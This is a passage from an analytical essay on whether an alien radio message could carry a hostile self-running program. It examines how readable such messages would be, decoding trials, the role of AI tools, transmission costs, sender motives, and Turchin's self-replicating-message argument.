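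Running a message may be part of reading it. Fitzpatrick explained in CosmicOS (2014) that he wanted to use simulations as a compact way to describe a world, and a reader who refused to run them would miss most of the content. Simulations were similarly important in A Sign in Space, an art project that sent a mock alien message from a spacecraft orbiting Mars in May 2023. According to ESA's *Alien signal decoded* (2024), 5,000 volunteers extracted the message from the radio data in ten days, but decoding it took much longer. A father and daughter succeeded after running simulations for days. DePaulis, in *A Sign in Space Message Decoded*, quotes the father as saying that he used a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that a computer updates repeatedly by a fixed rule. It produced an image of five amino acids. The volunteers knew that humans had made the message, so they had no reason to be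 careful, and people might behave differently with a real one. But a rule that people must analyze a message before running it would be hard to apply to one like this.

Turchin describes four kinds of bait. The senders might promise to solve all medical and energy problems, or offer one group of receivers power over the others. They might warn of an enemy and invite humanity into a protective alliance. Or they might offer access to a galactic network that requires a more powerful receiver with computers. He concedes that any of these offers could be genuine. Explaining them would take far more shared language than describing a computer. But Turchin does not think bait is essential, because someone might run the program out of curiosity.

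He puts more weight on rivalry. If one country has the message, others will build telescopes to receive it too, because they cannot be sure that the first will keep a promise not to run the program. Garrett (2026), in *Beyond the Beacon*, expects similar competition from companies. Some of them have the computers, AI systems and even ground stations to work on a strong signal independently, and they have no obligation to disclose what they find. A company could profit by being the first to decode and apply the content, even if it did not control the signal. Garrett lists running instructions that nobody understands among the risks, though he calls this case more speculative and thinks the risks of secrecy are worse than those of openness. He also points out that nobody can withdraw content once many people have copied it.

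Caution would not necessarily stop a government from running the program either. Hippke and Learned imagine a small official group that keeps the message secret and runs the program on an isolated computer on the Moon, with fusion bombs ready to destroy it. The group strongly distrusts the program but runs it out of curiosity.

The usual reply to the sceptics is that once the code is public, someone will run it. If 10,000 people have a copy and each independently has a one in a thousand chance of trying it, the chance that nobody does is about one in 22,000. If each has only a one in a million chance, the chance that anyone tries it is about 1%. One in a thousand seems closer to the truth for a famous program that anybody could start at home, although people's decisions are not independent and a convincing warning might deter thousands of them at once.

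But the reply assumes that the person who runs the program has a powerful enough computer. If a seed AI needs a data centre, it would do little on a curious person's laptop, and only a few companies and governments could decide whether to run it. They have security staff and a lot to lose, so Siemion's expectation of caution is more plausible for them than for the public. But Turchin and Garrett expect these same organisations to race one another.

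## Would anyone be able to understand the message?

Engineers can imitate an alien computer only if they can read the senders' description of it, and many sceptics doubt that they could. Shostak, in his article for the SETI Institute, expects a real message to be about as understandable as a digital television signal would have been to the radio pioneer Guglielmo Marconi. The sceptics are right that nobody can run a program without recognising that it is one and working out what each instruction makes the machine do. But "understanding a message" can mean several things, and running an invited program does not require all of them.

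| Stage | What people have to do | Does an invited program need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Notice that a signal is artificial | Yes |
| Extraction | Turn the variations in the signal into a string of symbols | Yes, with almost no errors |
| Structure | Find where the units begin and end, such as the rows of a picture | Yes, at least in the introduction |
| Meaning | Work out what the symbols stand for | Only for the description of the computer, unless there is bait |
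| Action | Imitate the computer and load the program | Yes |

Nobody has to read the program itself, just as most people who use a phone could not read its software. The description of the computer is harder, because the reader has to get it exactly right. The table of Minsky's small universal machine, for example, has up to 28 entries. Each entry gives one of four symbols to write, one of two directions and one of seven next states, which makes 56 possibilities per entry and about 10⁴⁹ possible tables, far too many to guess. But the senders can reveal one entry by showing the tape and the state of the machine before and after a single step, so 28 such examples would reveal the whole table. The senders' main difficulty is to convey that these are examples, and what they are examples of.

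### How a message can explain itself

Marconi would have failed to decode a digital television signal because engineers compress it for receivers that already have the standard built in. The senders of a self-explaining message would instead start from what they expect any reader to know. Coyne (2021), in *cryptography for space aliens*, calls this "anticryptography", the historian David Kahn's word for designing a code to be as clear as possible.

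The most thorough attempt at a language that aliens could understand is Lincos, short for *lingua cosmica*, which the mathematician Hans Freudenthal published as a book in 1960. People often teach a word by pointing at something, which nobody can do by radio. Shells and Pebbles' *A Genealogy of Freudenthal's Lincos, Part II* (2026) explains that Freudenthal instead taught numbers and lengths of time with signals that are examples of what they mean, so three pulses mean three. He assumed that his readers already knew mathematics and used it to teach them the language.

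Even arithmetic can be ambiguous. Suppose the message consists of four pulses, an unknown word POF, two pulses, an unknown word RIK, and six pulses. This looks like 4 + 2 = 6, but Freudenthal (1980) pointed out in *Towards a Cosmic Language* that POF could mean "equals" and RIK "subtracted from", giving 4 = 6 − 2. He therefore began with sentences that contain only one unknown word, such as 4 RIK 4. Once the reader knows "equals", the sender can safely introduce "plus". Shorter numerals then replace the rows of pulses, and variables follow. After several examples such as 3 + 7 = 7 + 3 and 3 + 11 = 11 + 3, the reader sees 3 + A = A + 3. Freudenthal introduced "implies" by putting the new word between pairs of formulas in which the second always follows from the first. He introduced seconds as a unit of time by sending a long pulse with a number, then pulses of other lengths with proportional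 numbers.

Human behaviour takes much more work to explain. In *Were it Perfect, Would it Work Better?*, Bassi goes through one of Freudenthal's little plays, in which one character asks another for the x that makes 4x equal 10. The answers 10/4 and 1/4 both get the response "Mal", while 5/2 gets "Ben". Since 10/4 is correct but not in its lowest terms, an attentive reader can infer that "Mal" expresses disapproval rather than meaning "false". Freudenthal used such methods to work up to promising, permitting and wishing. He reckoned that about two hundred words, not counting mathematics and logic, took several hundred pages to explain.

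A message can describe a simple computer using little more than the mathematics and logic at its beginning, but the bait needs the difficult later part. Hippke and Learned wrote the greeting for their imaginary galactic library in English, but a real sender would first have to teach words for friendship and for offering something. Bassi thinks that readers of Lincos would need mental states like those of humans and a similar way of handling context and implication. For the arithmetic, they would need only similar ideas about numbers and a feeling that a longer pause marks a bigger break. So a sender might well manage to describe a computer but fail to explain the offer of a cure for cancer. The reader would then have only curiosity as a reason to start the program, which Turchin thinks could be enough.

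The other standard method is to send a picture. The Arecibo message, which astronomers transmitted in 1974, has 1,679 bits. Because 1,679 is the product of two primes, 23 and 73, the bits fit into a rectangle only with 23 or 73 columns, apart from a single line, and only one of these arrangements gives a picture. In an essay that preceded his article on alien programs, McConnell calls digitised images almost trivially easy to decode. The reader has to guess one side of the grid, the number of bits per dot and the order of those bits, and can try every combination. The senders could include a picture of a nebula that both sides can observe, so that the reader could check colours and brightness. McConnell also suggests labelling things in pictures with number codes to build up a vocabulary. This approach works much less well for compressed pictures, which look like random digits until somebody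 finds the method of compression.

### Quine's rabbit and Rescher's aliens

Philosophers have given reasons to expect trouble understanding even a patient and helpful sender. In *Word and Object*, which also appeared in 1960, W. V. Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language is unrelated to any known to outsiders. A rabbit runs past and someone says "gavagai". The word might mean "rabbit", but it might also mean "undetached rabbit parts" or "a brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Pointing does not help, because whoever points at a rabbit also points at its parts. Quine argued that rival translations could fit everything the speakers ever say and do. His linguist can at least ask questions and watch people's reactions, but someone reading a message from ten light years away cannot do either in any useful time.

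Quine's problem matters less for a program than it seems to. Freudenthal's two readings of POF and RIK are a small case of it, since 4 + 2 = 6 is true exactly when 4 = 6 − 2. Every sentence of that form has the same truth value on both readings, and a calculator built on either would give the same answers. A more serious difficulty is that any finite set of examples also fits rules that give different results in cases the examples leave out, and a program might reach one of those cases. But a table of 28 entries has only 28 cases, and the senders can cover them all. They cannot do anything similar for "friend" or "promise", so Quine's argument counts mainly against the bait.

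The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued in the 1980s that aliens could have a science different from ours. They would live in the same universe, but their senses, surroundings and interests would lead them to ask different questions and form different concepts. The usual reply is that anyone who can send a message between stars must have a lot in common with anyone who can receive it. McConnell says such a species must understand information theory and communication systems, and will also know about images, whatever its main sense, because astronomy depends on them.

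This reply is stronger than it would be for aliens in general, because radio astronomers can only hear from species that build transmitters, which requires an interest in electromagnetism. But it does not cover everything the senders might want to say. McConnell doubts that humans would understand words for alien experiences, and gives the invented example of "brain lock", a state in which the several brains of an octopus-like creature cannot agree. Even then, a reader might work out how the unknown words relate to one another without learning what any of them meant. Rescher's argument implies that an alien physics textbook would be hard to understand, but it applies less to a rule for changing ones into zeros, which readers can follow without agreeing about what exists.

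### What happened when people tried

*Decryption of Messages from Extraterrestrial Intelligence Using the Power of Social Media* (Heller, 2017) recounts that in 1962 Drake sent a string of binary digits to the nine other people who had attended a SETI conference at Green Bank, West Virginia, the year before. He got one reply, from Bernard Oliver, another string of digits that formed a picture of an olive in a martini glass. Oliver had evidently seen that Drake's digits formed an image, though Heller thinks that even an educated human could hardly have interpreted its content. About a year later, an electronics engineer who had found the message in a magazine for amateur code breakers sent Drake the solution.

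This was a poor result for specialists reading a colleague's message. A longer message with more explanation did better. For Busch and Reddick's *Testing SETI Message Designs* (2009), Busch wrote about 75 kilobits of text in a language of the Lincos type and repeated each part three times on average. He deleted the first 10 to 20 percent and a scattering of later pieces, as if a telescope had tuned in late and suffered faults, and gave the rest to Reddick, who worked mostly with pencil, paper and a text editor. She noticed that two strings were far more frequent than the others and occurred almost equally often, and these turned out to be the opening and closing brackets. From there she worked out "equals", the integers, arithmetic, the masses of particles, the chemical elements and finally a description of the Solar System. The whole decoding took her about twelve hours.

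Reddick had the most trouble with the step from mathematics to physics. She already knew what the Sun is made of, and Busch had told her that the message, unlike earlier ones, was not a grid of pictures. Five undergraduates each spent up to an hour on the same message. Three found the brackets, and two of these also found "equals" and the integers. The decoded text gives the mathematical constant e as 2.78183 instead of 2.71828. This error did no damage, because the message also gave the square of e correctly and readers could recognise the number anyway. Someone copying out an unfamiliar program would not have the knowledge to correct such an error.

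Heller ran a much larger trial. On 26 April 2016 he posted 1,902,341 binary digits on Twitter and Facebook, presented as a signal from a star 50 light years away. That number equals 7 × 359 × 757, which gives seven pages of 359 by 757 dots. The first page is a frame that shows the size. The rest contain a page of counting, a page of prime numbers, a drawing of a wave, and pictures of an alien, a transmitter and some planets or moons. Each picture has two numbers above it, a length and a time. The length above the wave is the wavelength of the radio signal in the aliens' units. Readers knew the wavelength in centimetres, so they could work out the unit and find that the alien was 2.45 metres tall.

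Heller had received 305 replies by the deadline of 3 June, and 66 of them, from 71 people, were correct. The trial does not yield a success rate, because the 305 include questions, requests for hints and insults, and nobody knows how many others tried and gave up. About half of the solvers worked independently, and the rest had help from public discussion, including a spoiler on Reddit. Most solutions that arrived before the spoiler were wrong, and most that arrived after it were right. Heller also offered hints, one of which gave the three prime factors, and by asking six questions he practically told people to look for a height and a lifetime. He concedes that the questions may have steered them. Even so, many people mistook the time written above the wave for its period, when Heller had meant the 50 years that the message had been travelling.

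The data from this trial do not quite support the conclusion in Smithsonian magazine's *The Wow! Controversy and Decoding Alien Messages* that people who resembled Heller in culture and education were more likely to succeed. Most of the solvers lived in western Europe and eastern North America, but Heller had posted his call in English, and their locations roughly matched where people use Twitter. He also had no figures on those who failed. The magazine's broader doubt is more serious, because every solver had far more in common with Heller than with any alien.

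A Sign in Space, the mock alien message sent from Mars orbit, best shows how much time can pass between receiving a message and decoding it. Several observatories received it, and *The First Decade of Breakthrough Listen* describes this as a check on their procedures for detecting and following up a signal. According to ESA, about two million people downloaded the recording in the first week. Volunteers soon extracted the bits as an image of white dots on black, which they named the Starmap, but then they were stuck for more than a year. Ken Chaffin and his daughter Keli solved it on 7 June 2024 by following instructions in the message's header. DePaulis quotes Ken as saying that these told them which dots to move. Their simulation repeatedly moved lone dots around small squares. After 6,625 steps, the 625 dots formed the picture of the amino acids, which disappeared at the next step.

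It is still unclear what the amino acids mean. According to the television station KVIA, the designers do not plan to confirm or deny any interpretation soon, and Ken Chaffin said that he and his daughter had considered hundreds. They do not know whether the story runs from the amino acids to scattered dots or the reverse. Daniela de Paulis, the artist who led the project, thinks that people might never agree on the exact meaning of a real alien message either. A sceptic can fairly cite this as evidence that meaning is hard to pin down even when the sender is human. But the Chaffins had already run the simulation to the end before the question of its meaning came up, which took the rule and a great deal of patience. If the rule had been a hostile program, they could have run it without anyone agreeing on its purpose.

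Humans wrote all of these messages. Drake's colleagues, Reddick and the Chaffins had the same kind of body as the senders, lived on the same planet, and shared their history of mathematics and habit of drawing things in outline. No trial can remove those advantages. They also knew that there was something to solve. The artist Joe Davis once displayed the Arecibo message as racks of bottles in the science library at MIT, where readers had every fact they needed to decode it. He wrote in an email, quoted in Centauri Dreams' *SETI* (2023), that to the best of his knowledge nobody did. People argued instead about whether the bottles were art. This is some evidence about whether people would notice a message, but little evidence about whether they could read one that astronomers had announced to the world.

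The trials show that the average reader's ability hardly matters. Two of the 5,000 people who worked on extracting A Sign in Space solved it and published their method so that others could repeat it. The sender of a hostile program would need only one such success. Aliens who had practised on other species might also write more clearly than humans making a first attempt, though such practice would mean they had already succeeded somewhere.

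### What AI adds

AI tools help most with analysing a signal's structure. John Elliott, a computer scientist at St Andrews who has worked since the late 1990s on what to do after a detection, presented a method in March 2026 for judging whether a captured signal carries information. *Teaching Machines to Recognize a Message From the Stars* (Blue Marble Space, 2026) describes how he compares the signal with human languages, dolphin whistles and languages that robots have invented. An "affinity matrix" measures how closely the patterns match, and software calculates the signal's entropy, or how unpredictable its symbols are. AI systems then reason about the results faster than any person could.

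With Elliott's method, astronomers could quickly learn that a signal is more than a bare tone, but not what it means. The method might miss the most dangerous part of a message, because a program need not resemble a language and well-compressed data resembles noise. It would probably detect the introduction, which the senders must leave plain if anyone is to read it.

Others want to get further without assuming anything about the sender. In *Contact*, a novel by the astronomer Carl Sagan, scientists spend a long time trying to fit a signal into two dimensions before they realise that it describes an object in three. *An Optimal, Universal and Agnostic Decoding Method for Message Reconstruction* (2023) recalls this episode when it introduces a method meant to recover the form of such a message without knowing its code, though it grants that interpretation depends heavily on the observer. *SETI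 in 2022* (2024), a review of that year's research, summarises a procedure by Matessa and colleagues that moves from structure to characters and symbols, then to patterns and ratios, and finally to expressions of mathematics and physics. A computer could do much of the searching at each step.

AI has had less success at working out meaning, at least with texts not written for outsiders. On 24 November 2026 the data scientist Siva Raj announced that, with the AI assistant Claude, he had deciphered the script of the Indus civilisation, which flourished some 4,000 years ago in what is now Pakistan and northwest India. National Geographic's *Has Indus Script Really Been Cracked?* (2026) explains why the script had gone undeciphered for a century. Inscriptions are typically about five signs long, there is no parallel text in a known language, and scholars do not know which language the people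 spoke. Some doubt that the signs record language.

Claude first answered that the task was impossible without a parallel text. Raj pointed out that scholars had deciphered Linear B, a Bronze Age script from the Aegean, without one. The resulting method was to guess what each sign depicted, translate it into Old Tamil, Sanskrit and Munda, and check which language's names fitted the seals. Tamil fitted best, and Raj said he could read nearly two thirds of the inscriptions. But when the information architect Harsha Garlapati ran the same code with Japanese, he could "read" a seal in that language too.

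A method that can read the same seal as both Tamil and Japanese allows too many interpretations, and an alien text of only five signs would allow just as many. A long message that explains its own symbols would allow far fewer. If a reader has the wrong meaning for "plus", hundreds of sums come out false, and an AI system could check a million rival readings against them overnight. The many undeciphered human scripts are therefore weak evidence about alien messages, since they were written for people who already knew the language.

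Animal communication poses a similar problem. McConnell describes how the biologist Con Slobodchikoff and his team matched the calls of prairie dogs to whatever was approaching the colony. They found different calls for humans, coyotes and dogs, with additions for features such as size and shape. The researchers could do this because they saw what the animals saw. This is difficult with whales and dolphins. Statistics suggested that their communication system is sophisticated, but when McConnell wrote in 2021, nobody had matched their calls to particular meanings. Given enough recordings, AI can speed up the sorting of sounds, but it can't show researchers what the animals are communicating about. McConnell expects the same difficulty with any part of an alien message that resembles ordinary conversation, but much less with parts that the senders designed for strangers.

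A program for a simple computer may be the message content best suited to analysis with AI tools. Each instruction does something definite, so analysts can test a guess about it against the senders' worked examples, one step at a time. Once they know the rules, the AI systems that programmers already use to explain unfamiliar software could help explain the program, and would also write the emulator needed to run it. Better AI therefore makes the program easier both to run and to inspect, and it is not obvious which becomes easier by more. Writing an emulator for a small machine is a short, well-defined task, but there is no clear point at which analysts would have finished inspecting billions of bits that may include a learning system, and the surest way to find out what such a system does is to run it.

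### Clear enough to run

If no one can read the message, it can't lead anyone to run a harmful program, and experts don't need to inspect it. If people can read it, the objection from language fails, and the sceptic must rely on people's caution or the senders' lack of motive.

The need to make the message understandable is a problem for anyone who fears it. The senders must explain their computer clearly enough for strangers to imitate it, and strangers who understand that much will know that the long block of data after the explanation is meant to run on it. The Chaffins, for example, knew they were running a simulation. Even a decompression method has to come with instructions that a reader can recognise as a procedure. The senders can hide what their program does, but they can hardly hide that it is a program, and whoever decodes the introduction will learn this before there is anything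 to run.

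## Why would anyone pay to send a hostile message?

Senders need to write a message only once, but they have to keep transmitting it until somebody hears it. *The Interstellar Laser Beacons Hypothesis and the Cosmic Lighthouses Project* (Apai, Lin and Wagner, 2026) models a sender with limited resources who wants to change what the receivers do. The receivers must detect the signal, recognise it as a signal, interpret it, and then act as intended. The sender pays once for design and construction, and then pays running costs for every year on air. In this model, making the message persuasive is a cheap one-off task, and most of the money goes on getting anyone to detect it. Apai and colleagues did not have hostile senders in mind, but their model fits such senders well.

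### What a signal costs

The range of a signal depends on the transmitter's power P, its bandwidth B, and the antenna's gain G, which measures how tightly the antenna concentrates the power in one direction. Haqq-Misra, Busch and colleagues (2013), in *The Benefits and Harms of Transmitting Into Space*, give a formula which, at any one frequency, reduces to

r ∝ √(PG/B)

Doubling the range takes four times the power, or an antenna with four times the area. A faster message needs more bandwidth, which shortens its range.

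*Messaging with Cost Optimized Interstellar Beacons* (Benford, Benford and Benford, 2008) works out the cheapest way to build a beacon with a given range. If an antenna costs *a* dollars per square metre and a transmitter costs *p* dollars per watt, the total cost is *aA* + *pP*, where *A* is the antenna's area and *P* is the transmitter's power. The signal's strength depends on *A* times *P*, and the total cost is lowest when the builder spends half the money on the antenna and half on the transmitter. Doubling the range then requires doubling both *A* and *P*, which only doubles the cost.

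The Benfords used human prices of $1,000 per square metre for the antenna and $3 per watt for a transmitter that runs almost continuously, or as little as 3 cents per watt for one that sends short pulses. Using the same method, Billingham and Benford (2011), in *Costs and Difficulties of Large-Scale 'Messaging'*, estimate that building a beacon detectable from 1,000 light years away would cost $6.8 billion with a continuous transmitter and $1.2 billion with short pulses. Benford and colleagues use a rule of thumb that running a large facility costs about 10% of its construction cost. If that is the annual cost, running the continuous beacon for a thousand years would cost $680 billion.

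These beacons sweep the sky like lighthouses, which makes them poorly suited to sending a program. The most expensive of the Benfords' three examples costs $41.4 billion. They calculate that listeners 6,080 light years away could detect it with an antenna 5 kilometres across, the same size as the beacon's own. But its narrow beam has to sweep over 1% of the sky, so it reaches each listener for only about one second a year. With a bandwidth of 1 megahertz, it might deliver a million bits in that second, so a genome-sized program of 6 gigabits would take over 5,000 years to arrive. The sender would need 10¹⁷ watts to cover that whole 1% of the sky continuously at the same strength, which is several thousand times as much power as humanity uses.

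A readable message also needs a much stronger signal than a bare beacon does. Billingham and Benford looked at Cosmic Call, a message that a 70-metre dish in Crimea sent to nearby stars in 1999. A similar dish could read its bits, sent at 100 a second, from up to 3 light years away. It could detect the transmission from 108 light years away by adding up the energy over four hours, but this would blur the bits together. Making the message readable at that distance would have taken more than a thousand times as much power.

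Reaching one known star is much cheaper. Turchin, in *The Risks Connected with Possibility of Finding Alien AI Code During SETI*, quotes Carrigan's estimate that two antennas the size of Arecibo and a 1-megawatt transmitter could send a gigabyte across 50 light years in less than a day, using several thousand dollars' worth of electricity. Even signalling to many stars takes modest energy if the sender spends only a little time on each. *Transmitting signals over interstellar distances* (2013) estimates that signalling to 50,000 stars by radio, for ten hours each, would take around 100 gigawatt-hours.

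| Task | Cost at human prices | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Send a gigabyte once to a known star 50 light years away | Several thousand dollars of electricity | Carrigan |
| Signal to 50,000 stars for ten hours each | About $10 million of electricity | Energy estimate above, at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour |
| Build a beacon detectable from 1,000 light years | $1.2 to $6.8 billion | Billingham and Benford |
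| Build the Benfords' largest long-pulse beacon | $41.4 billion | Benford and colleagues |
| Keep 1% of the sky lit permanently at that beacon's strength | About $300,000 trillion for transmitters | 10¹⁷ watts at $3 a watt |

So the expense comes mostly from not knowing where the victims are or when they will be listening. The senders might save the cost of a beacon. *Interstellar communication. IV. Benchmarking information carriers* (2017) points out that a civilisation can become visible for nothing, because good enough telescopes would detect its industrial pollution or large structures. But being visible doesn't deliver a program, so a hostile sender still has to transmit it.

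Hippke and Learned argue that a malicious message is cheaper than sending battleships. This is surely true, but it matters only to a civilisation that has already decided to attack. Any other would compare the message with doing nothing, which is free. Billingham and Benford estimate that the Square Kilometre Array, a radio telescope costing about $2 billion, could search the whole galaxy for beacons at roughly the cost of building one with a range of 1,000 light years. A civilisation merely curious about its neighbours would probably start by listening.

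The weakness of the cost objection is that it assumes senders have human budgets. The Sun puts out nearly 4 × 10²⁶ watts, so a civilisation that captured the light of a similar star could run the permanent broadcast on less than a billionth of that power. Benford and colleagues themselves call galactic beacons "plausible luxuries", even for humans. High costs rule out casual or poor senders, but a very rich sender would need only a slight reason to transmit.

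### Catching a civilisation at the right moment

Turchin divides civilisations into naïve ones, which have radio telescopes and computers but no strong AI of their own, and expert ones, which have an AI that can recognise an attack. He thinks the naïve stage may last only a few decades. Human computers date from the 1940s, so humanity's naïve stage may well be shorter than a century. Nobody can run the program in a hostile message before this stage, and the program may no longer work afterwards.

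A sender could hit such a small target by waiting for the victims' own radio signals. Haqq-Misra and colleagues estimate that a one-square-kilometre antenna array could detect a television station's carrier wave, the steady tone underneath the broadcast, from about 50 light years away. But at that distance the signal and the reply together take a century, so only closer senders can react in time. Apai and colleagues cite a count of roughly 3,000 stars within 65 light years, so fewer lie within 50.

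A sender further away has to transmit without knowing whether anyone is there. It could target planets with signs of life, such as oxygen in the air, but Earth's atmosphere has contained oxygen for about 2.4 billion years, or 24 million centuries. A sender that picked one of those centuries at random would have a one in 24 million chance of reaching Earth during the naïve stage.

A sender could transmit for as long as the planet lasts, but Carrigan's 1-megawatt transmitter would use about $900,000 of electricity a year, or about $2,000 trillion over 2.4 billion years, to target a single star. Transmitting on just one day a year would cut the bill by a factor of 365 and still reach a century-long naïve stage a hundred times, but people would have to be watching the right star on the right day. The equipment would also have to last for billions of years, whereas Apai and colleagues expect serious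 projects to use simple, highly automated lasers and run for centuries or millennia.

This objection is stronger than the one from cost, because wealth does not lengthen the naïve stage. But it depends on Turchin's assumption that a civilisation's own AI would protect it. He has doubts about this himself, and suggests that a human-built AI might fall victim to an alien one with a lead of millions of years. If it did, the period of vulnerability would have no clear end, and a patient sender would have much better odds.

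### What the sender would gain

Shostak, in his article for the SETI Institute, finds it hard to think of anything humans could do for technically advanced aliens that the aliens could not do more easily themselves. He compares aliens who threaten us to modern humans threatening Neanderthals with nuclear war unless they wash our cars. He also says aliens have no need to trick people into building destructive nanobots, because humans will build them without any help within a century or two.

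This is a convincing argument against blackmail, trade and theft as motives. Nothing that humans make is worth shipping between the stars, and a sender 1,000 light years away would wait at least 2,000 years for its first result. In *SETI and Altruism* (Centauri Dreams, 2020), Cooper makes a similar point about friendly senders, who may not know that anyone else exists. He calls it a huge gamble to spend so much on a message that might never get a reply, and a hostile sender would take the same gamble.

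But Shostak's argument assumes that the sender wants something sent back to it. Some senders might instead want something to happen here, such as the elimination of a future rival. A program already in the solar system could also use the matter and energy here, and the sender has no easier way to get at them unless its ships travel nearly as fast as its signals.

However, a sender who fears rivals has good reason to keep quiet. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of the field, describes a game-theory argument in which a civilisation does best to stay silent and immediately attack the source of any signal it detects. A hostile broadcast reveals its transmitter's position to everybody in range, including civilisations too advanced to be fooled by the program. The sender could reduce this risk by putting the transmitter far from home. Apai and colleagues propose beacons drifting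 between the stars, though their reason is that the beacons would not have to compete with the light of the home star.

### Whether old civilisations are peaceful

A more hopeful argument is that aggressive civilisations destroy themselves before they can harm anyone else. In *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011) cite Carl Sagan and William Newman for the idea that a long-lived civilisation may have had to outgrow aggression to survive. Baum and colleagues also argue that if exponential growth across the galaxy were possible, some civilisation would probably have achieved it already and humans would have noticed. The civilisations that remain are therefore likely to live within their means and have little need for anyone else's planet.

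Cooper thinks the argument from survival is faulty, because a civilisation can be at peace with itself and still hate everyone else. That peace might also depend on a dictatorship. Turchin gives the example of a fox, whose cells cooperate while the fox hunts mice. Long survival shows only that a civilisation did not destroy itself, which takes restraint towards those who can hit back. Humans could not hit back at a sender 1,000 light years away. Aggressive senders also need not survive long if they build a transmitter that outlasts them.

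The argument about resources is better because it relies on an observation, the absence of visible empires, rather than a guess about character. But Baum and colleagues list several exceptions to it themselves. A civilisation might expand as fast as it sustainably can and take whatever is in its way. It might care about all life equally and decide that humans threaten the rest, or that it could support more lives with Earth's resources. Or it might mean no harm but lose control of an AI it had built. They give no probabilities for any of these, and say that the number of harmful scenarios they list does not indicate how likely harm is.

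Caballero (2022), in *Estimating the prevalence of malicious extraterrestrial civilizations*, extrapolates from human history to estimate the probability that present-day humanity would invade another inhabited planet if it could. He counted the invasions that 51 countries launched between 1915 and 2022. For each country, he multiplied its share of the invasions by its share of the world's military spending. He then added up the results and divided the total by 195, the number of countries in the world. This gave a probability of 0.026%, or 0.028% at the upper limit.

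He then noted that over about fifty years the frequency of invasions had fallen by 1.15% a year, while energy use had grown by 2.24% a year. At that rate, humanity will use 10¹⁶ watts in about 260 years, the level at which he assumes a civilisation can travel to nearby stars. By then the probability will have fallen to 0.0014%. He multiplied this by 15,785, an upper estimate of the number of civilisations in the galaxy, and got 0.22 malicious civilisations.

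The arithmetic up to this point is right, but the method is very weak. Multiplying a share of invasions by a share of spending does not give a probability, and dividing by 195 makes humanity look more peaceful the more countries it has. The United States alone accounts for about two thirds of the total. Including the decline in invasions lowers the estimate from 4.4 malicious civilisations to 0.22. The data also come from one species over one century and concern only invasion by ship, but a civilisation that would never send an army might still send a program.

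Caballero's best-known result is the chance that a particular planet to which humans send a message is home to a malicious civilisation. He gives 5.52 × 10⁻⁸ %, but dividing his estimate of 0.22 malicious civilisations in the galaxy by his 40 billion habitable planets gives a figure a hundred times smaller. Both figures apply only to people who transmit. Someone who listens can receive a broadcast from any planet in range, so the relevant number for them is the 0.22. If malicious civilisations arise independently, an average of 0.22 means a chance of about 20% that the galaxy contains at least one, which is not reassuring if taken at face value.

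### One exception is enough

Hippke and Learned expect that if there are many civilisations, some will be good and some bad. Turchin goes further, saying that a single rogue civilisation is enough, even if all the others are moral. This is a good reply to anyone who relies on the character of the average alien. If there are 10,000 civilisations and one in a thousand is willing to send a hostile program, about ten should be willing to send one.

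The possibility of a rogue sender is a weaker reply to the objections from cost and timing, which apply to the rogue as well. If only one civilisation in a billion would think the broadcast worth the trouble, 10,000 civilisations would probably not include one. Turchin reaches a large enough number by counting civilisations in billions of galaxies, but most of those galaxies are extremely far away. A sender a billion light years away is a million times as distant as one at 1,000 light years, and even with the Benfords' most economical design, its broadcast would cost a million times as much.

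Turchin also lists motives, several of which require no malice. The senders might want to study the universe by sending a program that builds research probes wherever it runs and reports back. They might want a base ready before their slower spacecraft arrive. They might hope to become immortal by transmitting their memories. One faction might transmit in defiance of another. The message could even be a work of art.

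These motives are not equally plausible. Research is the most plausible, because information is the one product that can come back at the speed of light, although a civilisation that only wanted to learn would have no obvious reason to wreck the places it studied. Immortality would require sending a great deal of data. Turchin says that a few exabytes would hold a whole civilisation, but at 100 kilobits a second even 2.5 exabytes would take more than six million years to send. A base for spacecraft makes sense only for senders who plan to come here anyway. Cooper suggests one-off reasons for transmitting, such as a religious gospel or a dying species' last farewell. These seem at least as likely as anything on Turchin's list, and neither requires sending a program. Even such messages could cause harm, because, as Garrett points out, people might misinterpret harmless information or act on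 a mistaken decoding.

Nobody can rule out motives that humans would not understand. Michael Michaud, who wrote a book about contact with alien civilisations, told Centauri Dreams that speculation about alien behaviour rests on "belief, preference, or analogies with ourselves". This undermines confident claims of danger as much as confident claims of safety. The problems of power and timing depend much less on psychology, because senders with any motive have to supply the power and reach a civilisation that can run the program but cannot yet defend itself.

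A sender who overcomes these two obstacles must be either very close or enormously rich and patient, and must want something it can get without having anything delivered to it. Such senders are possible, but they are a much narrower category than "hostile aliens". Both objections assume that the sender decides whether the broadcast is worthwhile, so they are weaker if nobody made that decision, as with a program that spreads because its copies transmit more copies.

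## Would self-copying messages crowd out harmless ones?

If a program makes its receivers transmit it onward, its author pays for only one broadcast, because each captured civilisation pays for the next. This is the basis of Turchin's selection argument, which is the best answer to doubts about motive. It starts from two premises:

1. At least one civilisation has transmitted a message that makes its receivers rebroadcast it.
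2. Captured civilisations spend far more on transmitting than other civilisations do.

Turchin concludes that most messages come from captured senders, so anyone who receives a message will probably receive one of theirs. He compares this to a body that takes in a million harmless viruses and one dangerous one. Soon the body contains trillions of copies of the dangerous virus and still only a million of the harmless ones.

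A sceptic may be right that almost no civilisation would want to send a self-copying message. The argument needs only one sender among billions, and after that the original sender's reasons no longer matter. But it also assumes that each captured civilisation captures at least one more on average. Turchin examines only part of this assumption, the number of civilisations within reach.

### The ten-million figure

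Turchin estimates that humanity spends less than a million dollars on deliberate transmissions to the stars, or about one hundred-millionth of its resources. That implies total resources of about $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output. The other half of the calculation is in an earlier draft, where he supposes that a captured civilisation would devote tens of per cent of its energy to transmitting, as organisms do to reproduction. If the share is 10%, then

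0.1 ÷ 0.00000001 = 10,000,000

and one captured civilisation transmits as much as ten million that behave like Earth.

In his first draft, he based a figure of one million on the budget for listening, tens of millions of dollars, which is unrelated to how much anyone transmits. With a captured share of 10%, that budget would have given only 100,000.

The figure of ten million thus depends on one species' habits at an early stage of its use of radio. Turchin says the proportion is unlikely to change much in more advanced civilisations, but he gives no reason. Civilisations may also behave differently from one another. Suppose one uncaptured civilisation in a million spends 10% of its resources broadcasting a gospel or a farewell. Ten million civilisations would include ten of these, and together they would transmit ten times as much as the captured one.

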